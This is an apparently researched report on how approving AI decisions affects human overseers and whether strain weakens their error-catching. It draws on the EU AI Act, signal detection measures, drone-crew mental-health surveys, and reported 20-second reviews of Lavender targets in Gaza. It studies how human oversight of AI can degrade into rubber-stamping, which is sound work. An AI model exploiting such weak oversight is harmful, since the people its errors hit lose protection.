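# The psychological cost to people who approve AI decisions, and its effect on the quality of oversight

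## Who approves AI decisions, and how can we tell whether they do it well?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Often their job is to approve or reject the system's output. For example, a facial recognition system may compare a face on camera with a stored list and report a match. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the organisation using such a system will have to wait until at least two trained people have each checked and confirmed the match before it acts. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out this rule and the exception that EU or national law can make for police, border and asylum authorities. Each checker compares two images, decides, and moves on to the next pair. Most of the matches may well be right, but carelessly approving a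 wrong one can get the wrong person stopped.

An overseer is anyone assigned to review, approve, correct or stop what an AI system proposes or does. This report covers how that work affects overseers over months or years, and whether they still catch the system's errors when they are distressed, exhausted or bored.

### Approving and monitoring

The two face checkers work at an approval gate, where the system cannot proceed until a person says yes. Many other overseers watch systems that run without their approval. Someone monitoring a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard, for example, can halt a robot, but the robots go on picking items whether or not that person is paying attention. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares approval to a gate and the power to step in to a switch, and distinguishes them by what happens when the person does nothing. An older scale of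 automation, well known in engineering, puts the two arrangements at neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. An overseer who falls asleep therefore blocks every suggestion at level 5 but lets every one through at level 6.

Monitoring can also happen after the fact. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study in which eight university tutors read anonymised logs of chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. Students had already read any bad answers the tutors found, so the comments could only improve later answers, and the researchers fed them back into the system only once. Baum and Laux add another kind of control, in which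 people set limits in advance. It suits systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene, such as a car's emergency braking, whose sensitivity someone can adjust beforehand. The same car may require the driver to confirm each lane change, which is a gate, but pick its own route unless the driver overrules it.

Some researchers use the word "overseer" more narrowly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of an AI system in a particular task. In one of their examples, software marks possible bleeding on CT scans of the head. They class the radiologist who reads the scan with the software's help as a user. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether the software is getting worse over time. Baum and Laux are stricter about approval. They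 hold that a person who must click "approve" on every output, and does so without real judgment, provides no oversight. By that standard, many people who approve AI decisions are not overseers. But they do this work for whole shifts, and if it harms people, it harms them too, so the broad sense is better for studying psychological harm.

### What the AI Act requires

Articles 14 and 26 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 is mainly a rule for the companies that build them. They must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

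- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation in place of one's own checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

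Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, complains that the Act contains nothing on whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. The complaint is mostly right about attention and motivation, but Article 26 does cover skills. The clause about automation bias touches on attention, but neither article mentions fatigue, distress, shift length or the number of decisions per hour. Neither specifies what "support" includes, so a deployer could take it to mean a help desk. Ordinary duties to protect employees' health still apply, because Article 26 leaves other EU and national law untouched. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying both articles, and could address these omissions there.

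As of December 2026 neither article binds anyone yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review recounts, until EU lawmakers postponed them that July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone and changed the dates:

- From 2 December 2027 the duties apply to systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment.
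- From 2 August 2028 they apply to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

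### Four kinds of harm

Four terms cover most of what researchers look for in people who do this sort of work.

| Term | What it is | What brings it on | How surveys measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral injury | Lasting guilt, shame or sense of betrayal | Doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deep moral beliefs | The Moral Injury Events Scale covers such events and the distress they cause; the Moral Injury Outcome Scale covers shame and lost trust |
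| Burnout | Exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of effectiveness | Long-term stress at work | The Maslach Burnout Inventory records how often a worker has feelings of each kind |
| Secondary traumatic stress | Trauma symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance and jumpiness | Exposure to other people's suffering | The Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale records how often each symptom occurred in the past week |
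| Disengagement | Withdrawal of effort, interest or feeling from a task that the person still formally performs | Tedium, lack of influence, or burnout itself | The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory has a disengagement subscale; the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale measures the opposite |

Imagine four overseers who approve an AI system's proposals to stop people's welfare payments. The first has a moral injury because one approval left a family without food, and years later the overseer still cannot forgive it. The second has never knowingly made a bad decision but is burned out, because the backlog never shrinks, and now dreads every morning. The third has secondary traumatic stress, which doesn't require guilt, and keeps having nightmares about the violence described in the case files. The fourth feels perfectly well but is disengaged, and clicks "approve" while listening to a podcast. Disengagement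 may be the most dangerous of these conditions for the families.

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Cynicism is part of burnout but also resembles disengagement, so two questionnaires can measure the same thing under different names. A single terrible event can cause both moral injury and secondary traumatic stress. All of these scales rely on self-report, and a high score is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis. They are probably weakest for disengagement, since people who have stopped paying attention are less likely to notice that they have.

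### Measuring whether oversight works

The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. This is hard to check. Langer, Lazar and Baum write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while testing overseers in all the settings where they work takes a lot of resources.

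Since the 1950s, psychology has had good tools for the narrower question of whether overseers catch errors. They come from signal detection theory, which deals with yes-or-no judgments on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying them to people who look for errors in AI outputs. Each proposal is either right or wrong, and the overseer either approves or rejects it. Rejecting a wrong proposal is a hit, approving a wrong proposal is a miss, and rejecting a right proposal is a false alarm. Approving a right proposal is called a "correct rejection", which is confusing here because the overseer approves. The hit rate H is the share of wrong proposals that the overseer rejects, so the miss rate is 1 − H. The false alarm rate F is the share of right proposals that the overseer rejects.

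A high hit rate proves nothing by itself, since an overseer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory therefore combines H and F into two numbers:

- **Sensitivity**, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is how well the overseer tells wrong proposals from right ones. Zero means no better than chance.
- **Criterion**, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is how readily the overseer rejects. Zero means no leaning either way, and a positive value means reluctance to reject.

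The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. We use d′ instead of plain accuracy because accuracy mixes a person's ability with their leaning towards one answer. The OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One scores 84% and the other 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0. The lower scorer separates old faces from new ones just as well, but says "old" too readily.

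Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A catches 75% of the wrong proposals and rejects 2% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.674 + 2.054, or about 2.73, and a c of about 0.69. Reviewer B catches 15% of the wrong proposals and rejects 0.2% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.84 and a c of about 1.96. For comparison, the table also includes a reviewer who rejects 3.5% of proposals at random without reading them.

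| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught, of 20 | 15 | 3 | about 1 |
| Right proposals rejected, of 980 | about 20 | about 2 | about 34 |
| Approval rate | 96.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Correct decisions | 97.5% | 98.1% | 94.6% |
| d′ | 2.73 | 1.84 | 0 |
| c | 0.69 | 1.96 | 1.81 |

A manager who looked only at approval rates would see two people at 96.5% who both seem conscientious, and couldn't tell that one of them never reads anything or that B lets through 17 of the 20 errors. The share of correct decisions is misleading here. B scores higher than A, and so would someone who approved all 1,000 proposals unread, with 98%. When errors are rare, nearly all of the score comes from approving proposals that had no errors.

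A catches 12 more errors than B but also makes about 18 more needless rejections. So A is the better reviewer if letting one error through is worse than making about one and a half needless rejections. That is surely true when the errors are wrongful arrests, but it might not be when they are typos.

B misses wrong proposals partly because B is reluctant to reject and partly because B is poor at telling right from wrong. If B became willing to reject 2% of right proposals, as A does, but discriminated no better than before, B would catch about 8 of the 20, up from 3 but still only around half of what A catches. Psychological strain could affect either discrimination or reluctance. An exhausted overseer might take in less of each proposal, which would lower d′. An overseer who has stopped caring might notice a problem but approve the proposal anyway because a rejection means writing a justification,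 which would raise c. Guilt over an earlier approval could lower c by making an overseer reject anything doubtful. These are only guesses so far, but measuring d′ and c could distinguish between them.

Calculating H requires knowing which proposals were wrong, and in live work that usually means planting known errors or having experts re-examine a sample. Estimates are also imprecise when errors are rare. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 wrong proposals could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. If a reviewer catches every error, or never rejects a right proposal, the formulas fail and the analyst has to apply a standard correction. Langer, Baum and Schlicker raise a harder problem. Some AI errors involve unfairness, and someone has to choose a standard of fairness before those errors can be counted as hits or misses.

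### Why look at drone crews, moderators and labelers?

There is little direct evidence about people who approve AI decisions for a living. Faas and colleagues point out that most of the research consists of short laboratory studies, which can't show burnout developing. They also argue that badly designed work is one way oversight fails, so the lack of long studies limits what we know about safety as well as health. Three similar jobs have been studied for longer.

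Drone crews watch people remotely on a screen, take part in decisions to kill some of them, and often keep watching afterwards. Their experience is the best available evidence on carrying grave responsibility at a distance. But typically other people choose the target, the crew flies the aircraft and fires, and no AI system proposes targets for them to approve. Drone crews also work under military orders, and few people who oversee AI face such high stakes.

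Content moderators decide whether posts, many of which software has flagged, break a platform's rules. Their work is the closest match in form to approving AI decisions, because they judge a stream of items quickly and often have a quota. But moderators may see abuse and killings, which people who approve loan decisions or code changes normally don't. Harm from the images should therefore not carry over to those approvers, though harm from the quotas might.

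Data labelers sort, mark or rate the material used to train or test AI systems. Some judge AI outputs all day, which brings them closest to the overseer's subject matter, but usually no decision is waiting for their judgment. Baum and Laux complain that people use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who can overrule an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The two jobs do feel different to the people doing them, because a manager's mistake affects a particular applicant, while a labeler's mistake is one label among thousands in a training set, and the labeler will probably never learn whether it hurt anyone.

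## How often are drone crews harmed, and by what?

A military drone such as the American Reaper can circle over a village for hours while its crew watches from another continent. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, describes the usual crew as a pilot, a sensor operator who runs the camera and weapon controls, and a mission intelligence officer who keeps in touch with analysts elsewhere. Their work is comparable to AI oversight but is not an example of it.

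### A crew's shift

Crews spend most of a shift watching. They may follow one person for days, weeks or months to learn their daily routine, which the military calls a "pattern of life". Norrholm told Army Times that crews see people eat together and play football, and may get the order to kill one of them the next day. When a crew strikes, the sensor operator often guides the missile or bomb to its target. The pilot then flies back over the site to assess the results, so both see the carnage twice, as *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* points out.

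Drone crews drive home after their shifts. Duque, in *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field*, likens these shifts to "mini-deployments" and doubts that crews get enough time to decompress before they rejoin their families. Lee, in *The Distance Paradox*, quotes a British sensor operator who spent three days canoeing and caving with children from his local school. Eighteen hours after he got back, he was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it.

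An American sensor operator, whom Norrholm and colleagues call Tom, watched a man for several weeks before Tom's crew got permission to destroy the man's house. After the missile hit, a wounded person ran out of the back carrying a motionless toddler. Tom later had nightmares and intrusive memories of the child's body, felt excessive guilt, and avoided birthday parties. A clinical interview confirmed that he had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness last for more than a month after a traumatic event.

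### How many crews have symptoms?

Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, has led most of the surveys. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald et al., 2014) compares surveys from 2010 and 2012. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman et al., 2014) looks more closely at PTSD, and *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman et al., 2019) covers a later survey. *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* (Wood, Chappelle et al.) uses clinical interviews as well as questionnaires. Outside the Air Force, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) draws on a search of the medical records of all enlisted US soldiers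 from 2012 to 2014. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef et al., 2016) uses questionnaires given to Israeli operators.

| Study | Who | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2010 survey | 670 Air Force crew members (39% responded) | PTSD checklist; distress questionnaire | 5% at high risk of PTSD; about 20% highly distressed |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2012 survey | About 1,090 Air Force crew members (49% responded) | The same two | 4.3% with the symptom pattern of PTSD; 1.6% at high risk; 10.7% highly distressed |
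| Chappelle and colleagues, 2019 paper | 715 Air Force crew members who had seen a traumatic event live | Newer PTSD checklist | 6.15% met symptom criteria |
| Wood and colleagues | 85 Air Force operators | Clinical interviews and questionnaires | No current PTSD caused by remote warfare |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 Army operators among 678,548 enlisted soldiers | Diagnoses in medical records | PTSD in 3.3% of operators and 6.9% of other soldiers |
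| Gal and colleagues | 41 Israeli operators | Depression, anxiety and trauma questionnaires | Average depression and anxiety below clinical cut-offs |

The 4.3% and 10.7% figures almost certainly come from the same survey, so they don't confirm each other. One paper reports 1,084 participants and the other 1,094, but both report a 49% response rate and exactly 17 people with very high PTSD scores.

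The 4.3% and the 10.7% also measure different things. On the PTSD checklist, people rate how much each of 17 symptoms has bothered them in the past month, from 1 to 5. The 4.3% are the 47 people who reported at least one intrusive symptom, three avoidance symptoms and two arousal symptoms, all at a moderate level or worse. Only 17 of them had a total score of 50 or more, the usual cut-off for high risk. The 10.7% comes from a broader questionnaire on distress, which covers relationships, social roles and general quality of life, and many people with high distress had nothing like PTSD.

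The 6.15% in the 2019 paper doesn't show that PTSD became more common, because everyone in that sample had seen at least one traumatic event in real time and the researchers used a newer checklist. The interview study doesn't rule out a low rate of PTSD either. If 2% of all crew members had it, a sample of 85 would still contain no cases about 18% of the time.

Chappelle and colleagues compare the 4.3% with rates of 10–18% among troops returning from deployment, and with the 8.7% of Americans expected to develop PTSD at some point in their lives. The lifetime figure makes the crews' rate look too low, because the checklist covers only the past month. The roughly 3.5% of US adults who have PTSD in a given year is a better comparison, though crews would be expected to have a lower rate than the public because the military screens its recruits. In the 2010 survey, 5% of drone crews had high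 PTSD scores, compared with 2% of airmen in noncombat jobs at the same base.

Army drone operators were younger than other soldiers, had served for less time and were more likely never to have seen combat. Nelson and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences and still found that operators had a 34% lower hazard of a PTSD diagnosis than other soldiers. Because those other soldiers included infantry who fought on the ground, we can learn little from the comparison about whether drone work harms the people who do it.

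The Israeli averages are reassuring, but nine of the 41 operators had mild depression and 11 had anxiety above the cut-off. Operators with more than three years in the job scored about twice as high on depression as newer ones, and higher on stress. But Gal and colleagues made about 50 comparisons between groups and found only four statistically significant differences, where chance alone would produce two or three. The sample was also very small, with only eight newer operators in the stress comparison. Three of the four significant differences concern seniority, which fits the American finding that risk rises with time in the job, but they are weak support for it.

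### Why medical records show fewer cases

Air Force medical records contain far fewer cases of PTSD than the surveys suggest. *Drone Personnel* (2017) summarises a study by Otto and Webber that followed 709 drone pilots from 2003 to 2011. One in 12 had at least one mental health outcome, which could be counselling or a diagnosis, and their rates did not differ significantly from those of pilots who fly from the cockpit. According to Chappelle and colleagues, under 1% of drone crews in the Air Force records had been diagnosed with PTSD and treated for it.

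Part of the gap comes from definitions. A diagnosis, unlike a checklist score, requires a clinician to decide that the symptoms come from a traumatic event and seriously disrupt the person's life. Clinicians may also have thought that watching a screen didn't count as exposure to trauma. Norrholm and colleagues note that the American diagnostic manual only recently added indirect exposure through work, including through electronic media. The change came with its 2013 edition, after Otto and Webber's records end. One of Norrholm and colleagues' patients, whom they call Jane, had reviewed footage of drone accidents and unintended casualties for six years. She said, "I just watched videos. I can't have PTSD," even after an assessment found significant symptoms.

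The other part is that records include only people who ask for help, and crew members have reasons not to. They must meet strict medical standards to keep flying, and may fear for their security clearance or next promotion. Army operators were less likely than other soldiers to have taken a PTSD checklist (6.2% against 9.3%). Nelson and colleagues adjusted for this when they compared diagnoses, so less screening can't be the whole explanation for the lower rate. But an operator who hides symptoms from everyone avoids both the checklist and the diagnosis.

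Anonymity should make survey answers more honest, though perhaps not fully honest. In 2012, commanders emailed the survey invitation to crews, who could respond at their workstations during duty hours. The researchers promised that commanders would not see individual answers, but Chappelle and colleagues suspect that some people still played down their symptoms. Gal and colleagues had the same worry about Israel, where the community of operators is so small that respondents might not feel anonymous.

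Half of the Air Force crews didn't respond. The true rate was about 2% if none of them had the symptom pattern of PTSD, and about 6.5% if they had it twice as often as those who responded. Nobody knows whether this made the reported rate too high or too low, because distressed people may be keen to report their problems or may avoid the subject. The response rate was only 27% in special operations units, compared with 57% in Air Combat Command.

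All these surveys also miss people who have already left. Tennies (2019) describes intelligence analysts who still had insomnia, depression or nightmares up to three years after leaving the military. If the worst affected people quit, surveys of serving crews might understate the harm.

Probably a few percent of serving crew members have symptoms resembling PTSD, and perhaps one or two in ten are highly distressed. The under-1% figure is probably the share who were both diagnosed and treated.

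### Workload, or what they see and do?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still argue that most crews are well, and that the rest are harmed mainly by overwork and little by killing.

The crews' own answers support this. In 2012 Chappelle's team asked them to name their three main sources of stress at work. The most common were too few staff, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Crews described cancelled leave, six-day weeks and runs of four 12-hour shifts. The 2010 list was nearly the same, but included the strain of switching between war and home every day instead of administrative duties. No participant listed combat or firing weapons as a top source of stress.

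In 2012, the odds of high distress were also about twice as high for people who worked more than 50 hours a week, people on shifts and people with more than two years in the job. About a third of crew members had moderate or worse trouble sleeping, the most common complaint on the PTSD checklist. Most crews changed shifts every 30 or 60 days, which would disturb anyone's sleep. An earlier survey of 296 operators, cited by Chappelle and colleagues, found high exhaustion in 14–26% and high cynicism in 7–17%. Both signs of burnout are more common than PTSD symptoms.

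Distress roughly halved between 2010 and 2012. During that time, some units made their shifts more predictable and the Air Force placed psychologists in active-duty units. A drop after these changes would fit the sceptic's case. But some of the drop may be an artefact, because the researchers also switched from paper forms handed out in person to a web survey, and the later sample had fewer people with long service in the job.

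A bigger problem with using hours as evidence for workload is that a crew member who works 60 hours a week also sees more violence than one who works 40. Long hours could therefore raise PTSD symptoms through exhaustion, exposure, or both, as Chappelle and colleagues acknowledge. The 2012 survey had no question about which traumatic events people had experienced, so its results can't separate the two explanations. The statistical link is also fairly weak. Time in the job and weekly hours together explained about 3% of the variation in who met the symptom pattern of PTSD, and neither was clearly significant when the researchers included all the other factors they had recorded.

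The 2019 survey included questions about harm to bystanders. Working 51 hours or more a week was again associated with PTSD symptoms. So was the number of times a crew member had seen enemy forces kill civilian bystanders, or had felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death. Both links to bystander harm held whether or not the crew had expected bystanders to be at risk. This is the best evidence against the view that only workload matters.

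The crews' list of stressors can be reconciled with this. A bad shift pattern wears people down every week, while the death of a child may happen once in a career, so someone asked about the main stresses of the job could reasonably name the shift pattern and still have nightmares about the child. In Lee's 90 interviews with the Royal Air Force's Reaper community, the incidents with the greatest impact involved killing or serious physical harm.

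So the sceptic is right about most crews, and probably right about the main causes of burnout. The smaller number with trauma symptoms need a different explanation. For them, these kinds of experience seem to matter:

- **Seeing graphic violence.** Jane killed nobody, yet developed nightmares and other symptoms of PTSD from repeatedly watching footage. Lee cites an Air Force surgeon who said that nearly one in five imagery analysts had seen a rape within the past year.
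- **Killing.** About 74% of the pilots in a study that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported had an emotional reaction to their first drone strike, whatever their previous job. But a reaction to killing someone isn't a disorder, and might be a healthy sign. The combat events that Chappelle and colleagues single out as predictors in 2019 all concern bystanders, not enemy fighters.
- **Being unable to help.** The British sensor operator who watched the beheading described himself as powerless. Crews who see enemy forces kill civilians are often in the same position, but the surveys can't separate helplessness from the effect of the images.
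- **Doubting that a strike was right.** This is plausible for someone like Tom, but researchers have measured it mostly by proxy. The nearest thing in the surveys is a sense of shared responsibility for hurting bystanders. A person can feel that and still believe the decision to strike was correct.

Staff shortages and rotating shifts could affect anyone who oversees a system around the clock, even if they see no violence. The risks from bystander deaths should carry over only to overseers whose mistakes can badly hurt someone, and perhaps only to those who learn of the harm.

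### Watching and striking

*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that crews who carry out strikes are worse off than people who only watch, as we would expect if killing were the main cause of harm. According to this review, strike crews feel more guilt and shame and dwell more on their missions, though their rates of diagnosed PTSD may be similar.

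The evidence behind this claim is thin. Xue and colleagues cite Nelson and colleagues' study of Army records for it, among other works, but that study put all drone operators under a single job code and did not compare those who carried out strikes with those who watched. Xue and colleagues also give the study's PTSD rate as 8.2%, when it found 3.3%. They may have confused the PTSD rate with the share of operators who received any mental health diagnosis in their first two years, which appears in Norrholm and colleagues' review.

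Better evidence comes from a 2022 study by Bufford and colleagues, which Norrholm and colleagues describe. It divided a large sample of crew members into distressed and healthy groups. Pilots who carry out strikes were more common in the distressed group, but so were imagery analysts, who mostly watch. Sensor operators, who often guide the missile, were more common in the healthy group. Tennies reports that almost a quarter of intelligence analysts have mental health injuries, though a figure that high probably includes much general distress.

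Pulling the trigger doesn't explain the pattern by itself. Analysts may study atrocities for hours with no power to stop them, while a strike crew can sometimes protect people. The jobs also attract and select different people. In Air Force records from 2003 to 2019, drone pilots and other pilots had fewer mental health problems than the rest of the service, while the drone crew members who support the pilots had about as many. All three groups had more trouble sleeping than the rest of the service. Pilots pass demanding selection, so their better mental health may reflect who gets the job more than the job's effects. Settling the question would take a study of comparable people assigned to watch or to strike more or less by chance, and no study here did that.

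### Has anyone measured moral injury?

Articles about drone crews often mention moral injury, but the main surveys measured PTSD, distress and burnout. A person can have a moral injury without any of these, so the surveys don't show how common it is. Tom's guilt and some of the accounts in Lee's interviews look like moral injury, but individual cases can't show how common it is either.

In August 2026, Air Force researchers presented a more direct attempt, *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026). They gave the Moral Injury Events Scale to about 375 active-duty personnel, and the answers fell into three groups: witnessing wrongs, committing them, and feeling betrayed. They also asked how often participants had seen 16 kinds of combat event on screen and how much support participants got from peers and leaders.

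Combat events were about twice as strongly linked to moral injury scores as social support was. The link was especially strong for events that involved noncombatants or made people feel responsible, which agrees with the 2019 survey on PTSD. People with supportive leaders tended to report less betrayal. Leader support also sometimes seemed to weaken the effect of events involving noncombatants, but not consistently.

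The scale counts events as well as distress, so people who have seen civilians die will almost by definition score higher on witnessing wrongs, even if they have recovered. Using the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, and repeating it over several years, would be more informative. Individual results deserve caution because the team ran 128 overlapping analyses. The team also suggests that people with the most morally troubling experiences may be more likely to leave, which would hide some of the harm.

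The presentation gives no figure for how many crew members have a moral injury. There is now fair evidence about which events are associated with it, but no good estimate of how common it is.

### The study Congress ordered

Congress required the Pentagon to study mental health among people who work with combat drones in Section 737 of the defense authorization act for 2026, as Task & Purpose's *Congress wants to screen drone operators for PTSD, depression* explains. The study must assess how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are among civilians as well as troops, and analysts as well as crews. An earlier text from the House Rules Committee (2025) called for comparisons with the crews of piloted combat aircraft and with people in combat roles on the ground. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025)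 describes the final draft in similar terms.

Those comparisons would help with several of the problems above, especially if the researchers ask every group the same questions. The study must also look at shift work, lost sleep, emotional disengagement and watching deaths remotely, so it could test workload and exposure together. It will probably say little about the short-range drones common in Ukraine. Molly Campbell, a drone researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the American military has too little experience with them. Participants' fear of harming their careers could distort the answers here too.

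The president signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), and the Pentagon has until 18 December 2026 to deliver an unclassified report. No results had appeared by early December. The tasks lawmakers set include reviewing the support available to crews and recommending better screening and treatment, but apparently not finding out whether strained crews make more mistakes.

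## Does approving a machine's choice lighten or deepen the sense of responsibility?

The drone crew members with trauma symptoms had often watched bystanders die or felt partly to blame for it. An officer who approves targets from a computer-generated list may never see the strike, and only confirms the software's selection of the person to be killed. It isn't obvious whether these differences make the work easier or harder to live with.

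### Moral distance and the moral crumple zone

Moral distance is the weakening of a person's sense of responsibility as the harm becomes more remote, physically or because something stands between the decision and its result. A recommendation from an AI system could have this effect, because the approver can attribute the choice to the machine. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, discuss the worry that soldiers who can blame the machine will take less care. The Prindle Institute (2024), an American ethics centre, argues that alienation from the consequences of our actions dulls the conscience, and that other people suffer as a result. If this is right, approvers feel less guilt but also check less carefully, which puts others at risk.

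The anthropologist M. C. Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, despite having had little control over them, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Approvers are obvious candidates for this role because their names are on the decisions.

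Elish's idea is about where other people put the blame, and it doesn't by itself predict what the approver feels. A scapegoat might feel guilty, or innocent and betrayed, and either could turn into moral injury. Moral distance is about the approver's own feelings, mainly at the moment of decision. One person could therefore experience both, feeling little while approving a hundred recommendations and a great deal a year later when an inquiry publishes the names of the dead.

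### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked up to 37,000 people as potential targets.

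About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and judged that 90% were correctly identified. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. Before a strike on the home of a supposed junior militant, the only identity check left was whether the target was a man. One senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. Common Dreams quoted him as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

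If the 90% accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking the target's sex would catch the women among them but none of the men. However conscientious they are, approvers who follow this procedure cannot tell wrongly marked men from real militants, so their sensitivity (d′) for that distinction is zero.

Even 100 targets at 20 seconds each take only 33 minutes, so the number of targets doesn't explain the speed by itself. B. said that, to save time, the army didn't require an independent review, and that superiors shouted at his team to bring them more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, the team lowered the threshold. Another officer defended the practice, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time.

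The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. An intelligence official later told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation.

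The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they say happened. An officer who spends only 20 seconds on a target still formally approves it. Elliott makes roughly this argument in *Expedient or Reckless?* and points out that the military never explicitly denied the 20-second figure. He adds that Israel reported strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour, which seems too fast for careful review. But the officers say the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender only about two weeks into the war, so the early pace is evidence of haste in general and doesn't show how long anyone later spent on Lavender's recommendations.

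In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that reports of operators having only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the military's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. This partly fits B.'s account, since he also described commanders who wanted a lower threshold. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. Some officers probably approved some targets within seconds, but nobody outside the military knows how common this was.

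### Did the officers feel less responsible?

B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." People often quote this as proof of moral distance, and it may be. But B. also said that everyone in his unit, including him, had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, and he may have meant that a cold system was less likely than they were to kill out of revenge. If so, he was still making a moral judgement, perhaps a mistaken one, about who should choose the targets.

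Other statements are closer to disengagement. The Prindle Institute quotes an officer who said that even if an attack is averted, "you don't care", and that because of the system "the targets never end". But a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham he was bothered that its training data included civil defence workers.

An article in the London Review of Books follows a reservist it calls David, who volunteered a few days after the attack. His surveillance unit began compiling target lists for the air force, and for the first few weeks he worked from early morning until late at night every day. He said some of his colleagues were shocked by the civilian deaths but would "compartmentalise their moral feelings", while others didn't care. As the death toll rose, he found it harder to accept, and in 2024 he and 41 other reservists signed a letter refusing to serve further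 in the war. The letter argued for a deal to free the hostages and did not mention civilian deaths, but in the interview David called the mass bombings "depraved".

David's story fits the idea that guilt can come late, but it is only one story, and the article doesn't say that he approved Lavender's recommendations. Another veteran in the article, Avi, said that technology "always makes it feel like you are disconnected from violence". Avi, who helped organise an earlier refusal letter in 2014, was commenting on reports of the new systems, not describing his own use of them.

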